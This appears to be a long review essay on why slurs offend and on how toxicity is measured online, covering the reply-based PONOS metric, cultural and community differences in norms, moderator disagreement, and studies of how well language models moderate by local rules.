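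Their account makes people a little like the filters that blocked "Scunthorpe", since both respond to a string of sounds or letters inside an innocent word. It also fits the evidence that people sweat more when they read aloud a swear word than its euphemism. The account is weakest in explaining where the associations come from. As Antony objects, the sound of a slur is not offensive in itself, so it presumably upsets people because they recognise a particular word, even if they do so too quickly to notice.

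She illustrates this with a story about a New York policeman who stopped the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser for lighting his pipe on the way out of a subway station. The officer admitted that the rule might not apply there, but said that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The officer heard an obscenity and took him to the station. Antony thinks the officer might have laughed if he had known the word was "Kant". Knowledge also matters in the loading bay, where Tom and the drivers could pronounce the slur identically and get opposite reactions.

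Antony thinks a slur is a word with a certain kind of history. Typically, outsiders gave the name to a group they were dominating or oppressing, and people who approve of the oppression have used it since. The word is more potent if the oppression continues or if many people would like to bring it back. She takes this part of her account from Anderson and Lepore but drops their claim that slurs are offensive because they are banned.

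The other replies to Stojnić and Lepore don't restore the ban as the main explanation of the offence either. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, argues that slurs offend because of their meaning. Stone (2025), in *Articulations and associations*, agrees that articulations matter but wants to study them together with taboos. The editor's introduction in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy describes his position as a combination of prohibitions, associations with words and connections between concepts.

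### A slur that nobody hears

All these explanations concern a slur's effect on listeners. Suppose Draco is alone in his room and mutters that Hermione is a mudblood. Nobody hears him. He is already as prejudiced as he could be, and his family's conversation would keep him that way even if he never used the word. His muttering therefore affects nobody, but it still seems wrong.

Someone who judges acts by their effects might answer that Draco is wrong to break a general rule against slurs, even when doing so causes no harm, because the rule does a lot of good. But a rule with an exception for confirmed bigots in private would do just as much good and spare them some inconvenience. It would also be odd to excuse Draco because he can't become more prejudiced, while blaming a mildly prejudiced boy for muttering the word because it might make him more prejudiced.

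A more convincing explanation is that contempt for people because of their birth is a bad attitude, and that Draco endorses it by using the word. By contrast, a patient who tells a therapist "I despise muggle-borns, and I want to stop" reveals the same contempt without endorsing it. If this is right, Draco's muttering would be wrong even if nobody had ever banned the word. A prohibitionist can point out that he breaks the ban even when he is alone, but it is hard to see why breaking it in private would matter unless something is wrong with what he expresses.

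Berezin and colleagues' framework scores the muttered slur no higher than zero, because Draco, the only possible audience, perceives no breach and feels no stress. They can accept both this result and the low score for the call to Joyce if toxicity measures only effects.

### The circle and a way out

Combining prohibitionism with the most common objection to it produces a circular argument, in which the word is toxic because people forbid it and they forbid it because it is toxic. The norm-violation account is open to the same charge, since Berezin and colleagues hold that broken norms cause stress and that societies make norms to prevent stress. If the only stress a norm prevented were the stress of seeing someone break it, the norm would be pointless, because people could avoid that stress just as well by dropping the norm.

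The circle disappears if the harm that leads to the norm is different from the harm that the norm makes possible. Suppose Marek's countrymen first arrived in the town forty years ago. Landlords turned them away, and people invented a name for them and used it with a sneer. The newcomers came to dread the name, although no rule forbade it. Over time, other residents grew ashamed of how the town had treated the newcomers, and everybody came to know that decent people didn't use the name. Using it today conveys contempt more clearly than it could when it was the only name most people used, because the speaker has passed over a neutral word and ignored a rule that the whole town knows.

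People ban the word because they dread it, and breaking the ban expresses extra contempt, so the explanation is not circular. Popa-Wyatt reports Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's view that people signal a hostile attitude by choosing a slur over its neutral counterpart, and Geoffrey Nunberg's view that slurs offend because they are the words bigots use. A ban strengthens both signals by giving everyone else a reason to stop using the word. The old word for "stingy" is an extreme case, because it began with no connection to the slur. The journalist Andrew O'Hehir, whom Lepore quotes, observed that almost everybody has now abandoned it, so a person who still uses it is probably trying to provoke.

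If knowing about the ban matters, people should judge a speaker differently when he clearly didn't know. Antony recalls a neighbour in North Carolina, a new estate agent, who told her and her Jewish husband how he had bargained a seller down, using a verb that is a slur against Jews. His expression changed as he spoke, and he apologised profusely. They believed that he had never connected the verb with Jews, so they had no reason to think he felt contempt. But a listener might still find the verb painful because of its origin, which his ignorance didn't change. Jeshion similarly thinks that breaking the taboo adds to a slur's offence but that this doesn't explain how the slur demeans people.

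This way out creates a problem for the norm-violation account. Forty years ago the name broke no norm that the town accepted, so by the 2023 definition it wasn't toxic, even though the newcomers dreaded it. Berezin and colleagues could say that it broke a general norm against belittling people, but the townspeople may not have thought that norm applied to foreigners. The 2026 version handles this case better because it depends on what each audience perceives. Newcomers who thought they deserved ordinary courtesy would have perceived a breach and given the name a high score, whatever the landlords thought. But those who had come to accept the sneers would still have scored it at zero, like the apprentice in the loading bay.

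### Words and exchanges

The prohibitionist attaches a norm to a word, as a moderator does by adding it to a list of banned words, whereas Berezin and colleagues attach norms to an exchange, including who is speaking, to whom and why. The prosecutor's quotation breaks a simple ban on the word but probably breaks no norm of the courtroom, where whether the attack was a hate crime may depend on the exact words. The drivers' greeting also breaks no norm between them, although software that can't tell who is speaking may flag it.

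People can also express contempt without a slur. Lepore and Stone point out that "those people" can be as offensive as a slur. Moderators couldn't ban the phrase without blocking many harmless messages. Prohibitionism is only a theory of slurs, so its supporters don't have to explain "those people", but anyone defining toxicity does. A norm against speaking of colleagues with contempt covers this use of the phrase as well as the slur.

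A norm about exchanges can still concern a single word. Most workplaces probably have a rule against saying the n-word at all, even in quotation, and someone who breaks it to make a point about spelling may cause distress. The Mandarin lecture is harder to classify, because a student's distress counts towards a toxicity score only if the student perceived a breach. Students who thought the professor should have chosen another example did perceive one, but a student who knew the professor had broken no rule and was upset only by the sound did not.

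## Measuring toxicity by the replies a message receives

To find out what each student in the Mandarin lecture perceived, a researcher would have to ask them. Websites can't question every reader of every post, and measuring readers' heart rates would be even less practical. Berezin and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of perceived breaches in data that websites already store, and chose replies. People often rebuke someone who breaks a norm, so hostile replies to a message may show that its readers thought it broke one.

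### Rebukes as evidence of a norm

In 2023 Berezin and colleagues argued that people in every culture react negatively when someone breaks a norm, and react more strongly the more inappropriate they find the behaviour. These reactions are usually attempts to change the offender's behaviour and strengthen the norm, so they can also show which norm was broken. Suppose Marek mocks the apprentice in the firm's group chat and another driver answers, "We don't laugh at people for how they talk." The reply is evidence that Marek broke a norm, and it also states the norm.

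Their method for building a dataset from such reactions starts with a language model such as Llama 2 or GPT-4. Researchers train it further on texts from one time, region or social group, for example British literature of the 17th century. They then use the adapted model to find norm violations through the negative reactions that followed, perhaps after showing it a few handmade examples. Finally, they extract the norm behind each violation and label it.

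The recipe builds on *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2018), which analysed 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 of the top forums on Reddit. A removal is fairly direct evidence of a broken rule, because moderators are there to enforce the rules. Readers' reactions can be found in many more places, including old novels and letters, but readers also react badly to things that break no rule.

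Other reactions don't appear in the replies. Berezin and colleagues note that the more severe people think a breach is, the more appropriate they find gossip, social isolation and confrontation. Of these, only confrontation is likely to take the form of a reply. If the other drivers complain about Marek in the canteen and stop sitting with him, a researcher reading the group chat won't see it.

### Counting negative replies

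In their 2025 revision, Berezin and colleagues turned the idea into PONOS, which stands for Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments. A person or a program sorts the replies to a message into negative, neutral and positive, and PONOS is the number of negative ones, N⁻, divided by the total, N:

PONOS = N⁻ / N

The measure has three variants. The net score subtracts the negative replies from the positive ones and divides by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1, and lower values indicate more toxicity. A weighted score counts some replies more than others. An early score uses only the first replies, so a moderator can act before the discussion ends.

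Suppose Marek's joke receives eight replies. The first is positive, the second neutral and the third negative. Of the other five, four are negative and one is neutral. The positive reply gets five likes and the others get none. Suppose also that the weighted score counts each reply once, plus once for each like.

| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PONOS | 5 ÷ 8 | 0.625 |
| Net | (1 − 5) ÷ 8 | −0.5 |
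| Weighted by likes | 5 ÷ 13 | 0.38 |
| Early (first three replies) | 1 ÷ 3 | 0.33 |

A moderator who hid messages scoring above 0.5 would hide the joke if they used the plain count, but not if they used the weighted or early score. The early score is low only because Marek's friends replied quickly. The net score also reflects whether the remaining replies were friendly or neutral, but it can obscure a quarrel. Four negative and four positive replies give a net score of zero, just as eight neutral ones do.

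All four versions leave out the last step of the 2023 recipe. They count negative replies without identifying a norm that the message broke.

### The 2025 experiment

Berezin and colleagues tested their approach on data from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit forum where people share and discuss posts by Black Twitter users. The forum was a sensible choice because older detectors had often mistaken harmless African American English for abuse. The test set contained 56 messages with 273 replies. Eleven people annotated the data, and the researchers kept the annotations of four, whose agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The threshold for calling a message toxic was a PONOS of 0.5.

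These numbers make the label on any single message uncertain. The messages had just under five replies each on average, and with five replies PONOS can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. A message with three negative replies out of five is labeled toxic, but it would not be if the annotators had read one of those three as neutral. Even with perfect annotation, three negative replies out of five are compatible with about 23% to 88% of the community disliking the message, and that range assumes that people reply independently.

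Dropping seven of eleven annotators is also a concern. Researchers often have to discard careless work, but an annotator can also disagree with the rest because she reads a reply differently, perhaps as a friendly insult between regulars. Researchers who treat toxicity as dependent on the audience have more reason than most to keep such annotators.

Moderators usually want to judge a message before anyone has replied to it, so Berezin and colleagues had a language model simulate the replies the community would give and predicted toxicity from those. They scored both these predictions and those of existing toxicity detectors against labels derived from real replies, using the F1 score.

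F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic messages that the program flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is closer to the lower of the two, so high precision can't make up for very poor recall. The table shows three imaginary programs on a test set with 28 toxic and 28 harmless messages.

| Program | Toxic messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
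|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags very little | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Flags about half | 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Flags everything | 28 | 28 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In the 2025 experiment, the model that simulates replies reached an F1 of 0.69, while the existing tools scored between 0.33 and 0.35. The difference is probably too large to be luck, even with only 56 messages. Whether 0.69 is a good score depends on how many of the messages were toxic. If half were, a program that flags every message would score almost as well (see the last row), so 0.69 would be impressive only if toxic messages were clearly in the minority.

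Simulated replies may also be too polite. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes an account of a study in which AI models wrote replies for three social media platforms, and the replies were consistently less toxic than those of real users. A simulator with this fault would predict too few negative replies, so its PONOS would be too low unless its makers corrected for it.

### A target made of replies

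The comparison with existing tools has a more basic problem than its size, because it favors Berezin and colleagues' own model. They defined a toxic message in the test as one with a high PONOS, then scored every program by how well it predicted PONOS. Their model was built to predict PONOS, while a detector like Perspective was built to predict how raters would judge a comment's text.

If a comment reads "You people are vermin" and four of its five replies cheer, its PONOS is at most 0.2, so a detector that flags it has made an error in this test. A detector that doesn't flag a polite comment with three hostile replies has also made an error. In both cases the detector may have done what its makers intended. The low scores of the existing tools therefore show that they measure something other than how people receive a message. To show that the tools are bad at finding toxic speech, researchers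 would need a standard that doesn't assume the answer.

Berezin and colleagues could reply that every test of a detector needs some definition, and that Jigsaw's tests likewise assumed one based on raters' judgement. This is fair, but it means the experiment can't decide between the definitions, so PONOS needs support from cases where people can tell independently whether the message was toxic.

### Unpopular opinions

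Some of those cases are evidence against it. Berezin and colleagues examined the extreme errors in their results and list an unpopular opinion about pay as missed toxicity. It is listed that way because the prompt, the written instructions for classifying replies, counts disagreement as negative.

Suppose somebody in Ana's department writes on the staff forum, "I think the drivers are already paid fairly." Ten people reply and eight of them disagree, mostly citing figures from other firms, so PONOS is 0.8. The replies are good evidence that the opinion is unpopular among people who chose to answer. But a reply such as "No, the depot in Hull pays 12% more" is no evidence that the message broke a norm or caused anyone stress.

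The message might still have broken a norm. Perhaps everyone at the firm knows that office staff shouldn't comment on drivers' wages, and perhaps a driver who can't pay his rent found the remark upsetting. But the figure would be 0.8 whether or not either of these things was true.

With a threshold of 0.5, PONOS works much like a majority vote. If the forum hid messages that lost the vote, people with minority views would have their posts hidden however carefully they wrote them. Others who privately agreed would see fewer signs of support and might keep quiet. In Bicchieri's account, people still obey norms that nearly everyone dislikes because they misjudge what others think, and a filter based on PONOS could contribute to that mistake.

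One remedy is to count only rebukes, which are replies that object to the act of saying something rather than to the claim itself. If only one of the eight critics on the staff forum writes a rebuke, such as "You've no business discussing their wages," the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.1. This would restore the last step of the 2023 recipe, because a reply that points to no norm would no longer count. But many people don't explain their objections, so rebukes can be hard to identify. "Wow" and "delete this" could be rebukes, and "rubbish" could be a rebuke or a view about wages.

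In their 2026 revision, Berezin and colleagues warn that neither controversy nor majority disapproval establishes that a message is toxic. The warning fits the formal framework, but following it gives up much of what made PONOS attractive. A program can easily count negative replies, but finding out why people wrote them takes a careful reader or a much more capable model, whose own judgements then need checking.

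### When the replies are the abuse

A negative reply can express disagreement with a message's content, but it can also be an attack on someone who has done nothing wrong. In that case, PONOS counts the attacker's hostility as toxicity in the victim's message.

*Users’ Behavioral and Emotional Response to Toxicity in Twitter Conversations* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2024) compares people whose tweets drew toxic replies with people whose tweets did not, using about 80,000 conversations. Those who received toxic replies were more likely to take part in the conversation, to reply toxically and to unfollow the people who had attacked them. Their sadness and anger after the first toxic reply tended to increase with the amount of toxicity.

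*Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the emotional results, measured emotion with LIWC-22, a program that calculates the percentage of a post's words that relate to a given emotion. The researchers matched 7,205 conversations that contained toxic replies with 7,205 that did not, choosing tweet authors with similar accounts. With other factors held constant, tweet authors' anger scores were about 78% higher when all the direct replies to their tweet were toxic than when none were. Anxiety scores were about 25% higher and sadness scores about 12% higher.

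These results give the norm-violation account some support from outside the laboratory, because people who receive hostile language express more distress. But the differences are small in absolute terms. Anger words made up about 0.28% of the authors' words in conversations with toxic replies and 0.18% in the rest. LIWC-22 is also a kind of word list, so it would miss an author who was upset but wrote calmly. The researchers describe the results as associations, not proof of cause. In the 2023 analysis, the amount of toxicity after the first attack was related to sadness but not to anger, so the later finding about anger may depend on how they set up the statistics.

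The researchers used Perspective to identify the toxic replies, which limits what the results can show about norms. They checked its labels against their own on 943 tweets and got 95% agreement. But only 64 of those tweets were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have agreed with them 93% of the time. A polite but contemptuous reply could easily have ended up in the comparison group.

In the conversations with toxic replies, an average of 40% of the direct replies were toxic. Perspective may have mislabeled some friendly swearing as toxic, and some of the opening tweets were themselves offensive. But if most of the toxic replies were hostile, they alone would bring many opening tweets close to the 0.5 threshold. A few more replies that merely disagreed would then lead PONOS to classify the person under attack as the source of the toxicity.

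Organised attackers could exploit this measure by brigading, in which members of one group arrange to flood somebody else's post with hostile replies. Suppose the firm's first woman driver posts a picture of her lorry and eight colleagues reply. Seven are pleased for her and one is negative, so PONOS is 0.125. Then twelve strangers from a forum that dislikes women drivers each leave an insult. Thirteen of the twenty replies are now negative, PONOS rises to 0.65, and an automatic filter meant to protect users from abuse hides her picture.

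Weighting can help if the website's operators know who belongs to the community and give outsiders little or no weight. But somebody has to decide who is an outsider. New members and people from the group a post insults may look much like brigaders, since they also arrive suddenly and have no history on the forum.

Even without an organised attack, replies are not independent judgements of a message. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022), an analysis of more than 85,300 conversations, found that toxic conversations were longer than others but had fewer participants. A few persistent people may therefore write a large share of the negative replies. Counting each person once would correct for that, but not for people copying one another's tone. In the same data, the first reply to a toxic tweet was related to the toxicity of the whole conversation, so one bad-tempered early reader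 might change how later readers answer. The early version of PONOS is the most exposed to this because it depends on the first few replies.

### Silence, approval and kindness

PONOS can also be too low, because many people who are upset by a message write nothing. A message with no replies has no PONOS, since the formula would divide by zero.

Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022), in *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*, tracked Twitter users for nine weeks after they tweeted. About 31% of those who received toxic replies showed no detectable reaction. About 12% unfollowed an attacker, which a count of replies would not include. About 60% joined the conversation under their own tweet, compared with 47% of other tweet authors, so about 40% of those who received toxic replies stayed out of it.

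These figures don't show how the silent people felt. Some probably laughed or never saw the reply, and others may have closed the app and felt sick. In the study of emotions, the people who received toxic replies wrote something after the first one in only 3,408 of the 7,205 conversations, so the researchers had no later text to analyse for more than half of the conversations. Any measure that infers stress from what people write also misses those who stay silent, and it misses the most frightened people most often if fear is what keeps them quiet.

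A similar problem arises on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Sokiyna, Herfurth and Sharma (2024), in *Stack Overflow Users Responses to Toxicity*, found that users responded to hostility with defensiveness, self-criticism and avoidance. Avoidance was common enough that the researchers warn of users leaving for tools like ChatGPT. A beginner who answers a sneer with "Sorry, stupid question" has been hurt, but a program might classify the apology as neutral. One who leaves the site won't reply to that sneer or to later ones, and if enough people leave, the forum's PONOS scores will fall because those who minded the hostility are no longer there to reply.

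In other places, the people who reply enjoy the abuse. Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, studied a thousand hateful posts on Gab, a social network especially tolerant of such posts, along with more than 1.2 million later posts by the same users. Likes and approving replies were common, while dislikes and opposing replies were rare. Most of these hateful posts would presumably have a PONOS near zero.

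Berezin and colleagues can partly defend that result. If a hateful post breaks no norm that Gab's users accept and upsets none of them, then it isn't toxic for that audience, and a low score is correct. The score is wrong only if someone reads it as a judgement about the post in general. But the people the post describes are also an audience if they see it, and they have little reason to reply to a crowd that hates them. Because PONOS is based only on replies, it can miss the reactions of these readers, which a moderator needs to know about.

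A message can score low even when readers noticed a breach and dealt with it well. *Responding with Kindness to Toxicity Online* (2024), a programme entry for an Association for Psychological Science conference, describes six studies with 4,423 participants and data points from experiments, interviews and Reddit. It reports that polite and understanding corrections improved the health of a conversation and the reputation of the person who gave them. If someone answers Marek's joke with "I know you're fond of him, but I think that one stung," she has perceived a breach and named the harm, but a program that sorts replies by emotional tone could well count hers as positive.

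### Asking readers directly

Researchers can avoid most of these errors by asking people from the relevant groups what they think of a message, whether or not they would have replied to it. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 40,000 toxicity judgements from people with diverse identities on 6,800 social media posts, or about six per post. They did this because most datasets combine such judgements into one supposedly correct answer, which erases differences such as a group's friendly use of a word that began as a slur.

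Existing tools, including OpenAI's moderation service and its o4-mini model, performed poorly on these posts, and did even worse when the researchers added a conversation around each post. This is better evidence for Berezin and colleagues' complaint about detectors than their own experiment, because the standard doesn't depend on who happened to reply. People who coordinate their replies can't change it, and it includes answers from readers who would have stayed silent on the website.

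This method has drawbacks too. Paying or persuading six people to judge each post is feasible for a few thousand posts but not for everything on a busy website, whereas replies are free. Suvarna and colleagues also used a language model to write the surrounding conversations, so the readers judged invented exchanges rather than ones they had taken part in. And a judgement that a post is toxic doesn't show whether the reader perceived a norm violation, felt stress or both. To test the norm-violation account, researchers would have to ask about the violation and the stress separately, then check whether replies to the same post predict either answer.

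## When communities have different norms

A British driver who announces a "fag break" is going out to smoke a cigarette. Berezin and colleagues used this example in 2023 to show why a definition of toxicity has to refer to context. They wrote that a moderator should not ban the driver but should definitely ban someone who uses the same word as an insult for a gay man.

This case is easier than it looks, because British and American speakers differ mainly over what the word means. Both groups may disapprove equally of insulting gay people, so a program that recognised the driver's dialect could apply one rule to everybody. Communities differ more deeply when they agree on what a remark means but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Everyone at Ana's haulage firm knows what "damn" means, but people object to it in the budget meeting and not in the loading bay. Berezin and colleagues (2026)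 mention cultures where swearing can show solidarity, while mild disrespect towards an elder or a teacher can cause more trouble than open profanity.

If toxicity depends on a community's norms, the same message can be toxic in one community and harmless in another. A critic may object that moderators can't use this definition to decide whether a message is toxic. Berezin and colleagues reply that every detector already relies on somebody's norms, because its makers have to choose data, instructions and raters. They want researchers to state whose norms they have chosen. This choice matters more when norms differ more between communities.

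### Shared norms and local ones

Reddit is a convenient place to study communities with different norms because it has thousands of separate forums, called subreddits. Volunteer moderators write and enforce each subreddit's rules, within a sitewide content policy. According to *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), these communities have posted tens of thousands of distinct rules.

Written rules don't show what moderators enforce, so Chandrasekharan and colleagues looked for norms in 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* describes three kinds: "macro" norms hold in most parts of Reddit, "meso" norms in certain groups of subreddits, and "micro" norms in a single, fairly unusual subreddit. A follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), sorted more than 40,000 of the removed comments by which of eight macro norms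 they broke.

The macro norms are evidence against the idea that every community has its own rules. But the study covered 100 popular forums on one website, all subject to the same content policy, which would produce some agreement by itself. Removals also reflect what moderators punish, and ordinary members may be stricter or more lenient.

Berezin and colleagues cite *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that behaviour one culture finds appropriate can seem highly deviant in another. As its title indicates, however, that study is about how people should respond to a norm violation. Two societies might agree that a man has behaved badly but disagree about whether to confront him or gossip about him.

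*Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* used breaches of this kind. Participants read about someone sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library, wearing headphones at a funeral or reading a newspaper at the cinema. A fifth scenario described someone using up a shared resource. The researchers chose the four everyday scenes because people in many cultures had judged them inappropriate in earlier tests. Participants then rated how appropriate it would be to confront the person, avoid them, gossip about them or do nothing.

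Differences in these ratings would matter for PONOS. Suppose people in one country think it proper to rebuke a rude stranger, and people in another think it proper to say nothing and complain to friends. The same rude message would then get far more hostile replies in the first country than in the second, even if readers in both places judged it equally bad.

People may also differ in how strongly a breach affects them. In *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023) questioned 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China about uncivil behaviour. Chinese participants felt more discomfort than British participants around people who behaved this way, judged them more immoral and did more to control them. Chen-Xia and colleagues attribute the contrast to China's more collective culture, but the three countries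 differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. In the Contextual Stress Framework, two audiences could agree on the breach, ν, and still have different levels of stress, σ. A threshold that suits British readers might miss messages that upset Chinese readers.

Raters from a single country can disagree too. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Nitesh Goyal and colleagues, 2022) examined how raters' identities affect the labels they give. Berezin and colleagues cite it, with two other papers, as evidence that raters differ even over a phrase as simple as "I don't like you". Random disagreement does little damage because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, but when disagreement follows identity, a majority vote removes the same people's opinion every time. If 80 of 100 raters find a remark about immigrants harmless and the 20 raters who are immigrants find it toxic, the official label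 is "harmless", and adding a thousand raters in the same proportions won't change it.

### When moderators disagree

Even a community's own moderators do not always agree on its norms. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) measured how often moderators agree, using five years of public moderation logs from 24 subreddits. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove something. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators had made opposite decisions on it, and 13.5% of all decisions belonged to disputed cases.

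The study used subreddits that had volunteered to publish their moderation logs, and most were political or controversial, so the rate of disputes may be lower elsewhere. On the other hand, the study counted a comment as undisputed if only one moderator had looked at it, although a colleague might have decided differently.

In many of the disputes, a bot (an automatic moderator) removed a comment because of a keyword, and a person then restored it. These disputes had little to do with norms. One bot removed a remark by a self-described "fellow europoor" because the word was in a filter for racism. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched", a further case of the Scunthorpe problem, because the letters "tren" were on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. Alipour and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often bots took part in disputes, 46% in one place and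 87% in another, so it's hard to tell how much of the one in seven is just people correcting bots' mistakes.

Other disputes were about judgement. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of the disputed cases in which moderators had recorded a reason, but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and organised raids by outsiders were also more common among disputed cases, while moderators seldom disagreed over formatting or links. To decide whether somebody is trolling, a moderator has to guess what the person meant, which is harder than checking whether a title is too long.

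When one human moderator overruled another, the one whose decision stood had been in the job 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners. It could equally reflect rank, since a newcomer may hesitate to reverse a senior colleague. If so, the final decision shows who had more authority in the team, not necessarily what the community accepts.

Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to approve or remove comments after reading each subreddit's name, description and rules. They measured success with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and for removals. The test contained equal numbers of both, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases they had disputed among themselves.

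The test counted the last moderator's decision as the right answer, so a score of 0.51 does not necessarily mean the program failed. If another moderator who knew the forum equally well would have decided the other way, there may be no right answer. Bicchieri's definition allows for such disagreement, because a rule can be a social norm when enough members, though not all, expect one another to follow it. A forum can have a clear norm against trolling even though its members argue about who is a troll. A toxicity score for a disputed comment should therefore come with an indication of how much the members disagree.

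### Teaching a program local norms

The usual reply to the objection that norms vary between communities is to judge speech by the rules of the community where it appears. In 2021 Park and colleagues published NormVio, a collection of Reddit comments for testing whether a program can detect comments that break the rules of their own subreddit. Those rules cover civility, but also formatting and staying on topic.

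In *GASTON*, Wloch, Hebert and colleagues (2026) used NormVio to test a program that learns about communities from their membership. They start by giving each subreddit a list of numbers. For each user, the program compares a subreddit where the user has posted with one where the user hasn't, and adjusts the numbers so that the first matches the user better. Subreddits that share many members end up with similar numbers. The program processes text only after this step. It links each post to its author and subreddit, and learns to reconstruct missing posts and links from what surrounds them. The training data contained 6.4 million pieces of text from 4.7 million users in 6,132 communities.

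One of the test comments came from a subreddit for people with body dysmorphia, a distorted view of one's own appearance. It read, "You're pretty enough to get a boyfriend? You're ahead of the rest of us." A model given only the text did not flag the comment, perhaps because "pretty" and "ahead" are positive words. GASTON correctly flagged it for breaking the subreddit's rule to be kind.

Across the whole NormVio test, GASTON had an F1 of 0.971, compared with 0.696 for the text-only model. Wloch and colleagues conclude that the community, and not just the text, defines what counts as a violation. Yet when they gave the text-only model a numerical description of the subreddit, its score rose only to 0.710. Most of GASTON's advantage must come from something else, and part of it may be information about users. GASTON represents each user by the average of the communities where that user is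 active. If people who post in certain communities break rules more often, this helps it predict removals even if it hasn't learned the rule.

The benefit also depended on the task. GASTON was better than the text-only model at detecting hate speech, with an F1 of 0.920 compared with 0.841. But it was slightly worse at estimating how offensive a comment was, with a typical error of 0.271 compared with 0.250 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wloch and colleagues attribute the worse result to the small size of the offensiveness dataset, which has fewer than 6,000 comments.

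A community's norms also include what kinds of comments its members welcome. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs can recognise such comments, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. It compared comments with scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in a subreddit's top 5% with comments from its bottom 70%. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a program ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

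| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking comments by how non-toxic they are | 0.45 |
| Best language model that had only instructions (GPT-4o) | 0.62 |
| Best model trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
| Best models trained on one community each | 0.74 |

The first row shows that a low toxicity score does not indicate that a community will receive a comment well. Language models given simple instructions also rejected more than 80% of the comments that members had liked. The models often rejected comments for swearing, or labeled short jokes as low effort. In gaming forums, they labeled inside jokes as irrelevant.

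Goyal and colleagues argue from these results that each community needs its own model. Their figures support training a model much more strongly than they support training a separate one for each community. Training raised the score by 0.11 over instructions, but replacing a shared model with local ones added only 0.01, while the local models' scores typically varied by about 0.04 between communities. Perhaps the 15 communities have similar preferences. No community supplied more than 5,000 comments, which may also be too few for a model to learn what distinguishes it from the others.

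Votes are also an indirect sign of norms. Members may ignore a comment because it arrived late, and a comment with no votes hasn't broken any rule. The data are from 2016 and 2017, so the subreddits may have changed since. Even so, VASTU suggests that the reply is difficult to put into practice, because programs learn local norms best from thousands of local examples, and most small groups, such as the drivers' chat at Ana's firm, don't have them.

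### Telling a program the rules

A small group could write down its rules and give them to a language model as instructions. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models this way. They wrote rules for four imaginary websites and asked the models whether each of 2,000 posts would break them. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed, so a model had to accept some very unpleasant posts. The table gives F1 scores for two of the models.

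| Website | Forbidden | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | All insults and immoral behaviour; hatred based on nationality or sexual orientation | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Live news comments | All immoral behaviour; hatred based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination by social class | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Live chat for video-game contests | Hatred based on sexual orientation or religion; insults about gender; discrimination against disabled people | 0.57 | 0.44 |
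| Programming forum | All hatred; prejudice about gender or nationality; insults about appearance | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Dong and colleagues think the models rely on how toxic the words sound and neglect the rules. One post in a video-game chat said that Nick was a millennial, "so he isn't good in person". The chat's rules allowed prejudice about age, but DeepSeek-R1 flagged the post anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took this rule into account and did not flag the post.

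However, part of the difference between the websites comes from how many posts their rules forbid. The shopping site's rules forbid a large share of the posts, which helps a program that flags everything. Such a program has an F1 of 0.67 if half of the posts break the rules, but only 0.33 if a fifth do. This can explain some of the trouble with the video-game chat, whose rules covered far fewer posts. It is a poorer explanation for the programming forum, whose ban on all hatred seems to cover more posts than the chat's rules did.

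Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, together supplied most of the reference answers, and people decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. The same three models were then tested against those answers, which probably raised their scores. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61. All of the models came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow unusual rules more reliably.

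Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model, still had this kind of problem. It was biased against the word "you" in other forums as well as in news comments. Yue and Vance gave it comments from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia and asked each forum's own question, such as whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. Among comments that human raters had cleared, Haiku flagged those containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than the rest, depending on the forum.

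In a sample of news comments, human raters found slightly less toxicity at each deeper level of a thread, while Haiku found more. The two trends differed by 1.24 percentage points per level. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself, the difference grew by another 0.26 points. It also grew when they showed Haiku the comment that each reply was answering. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the difference, so the word itself caused most of the error.

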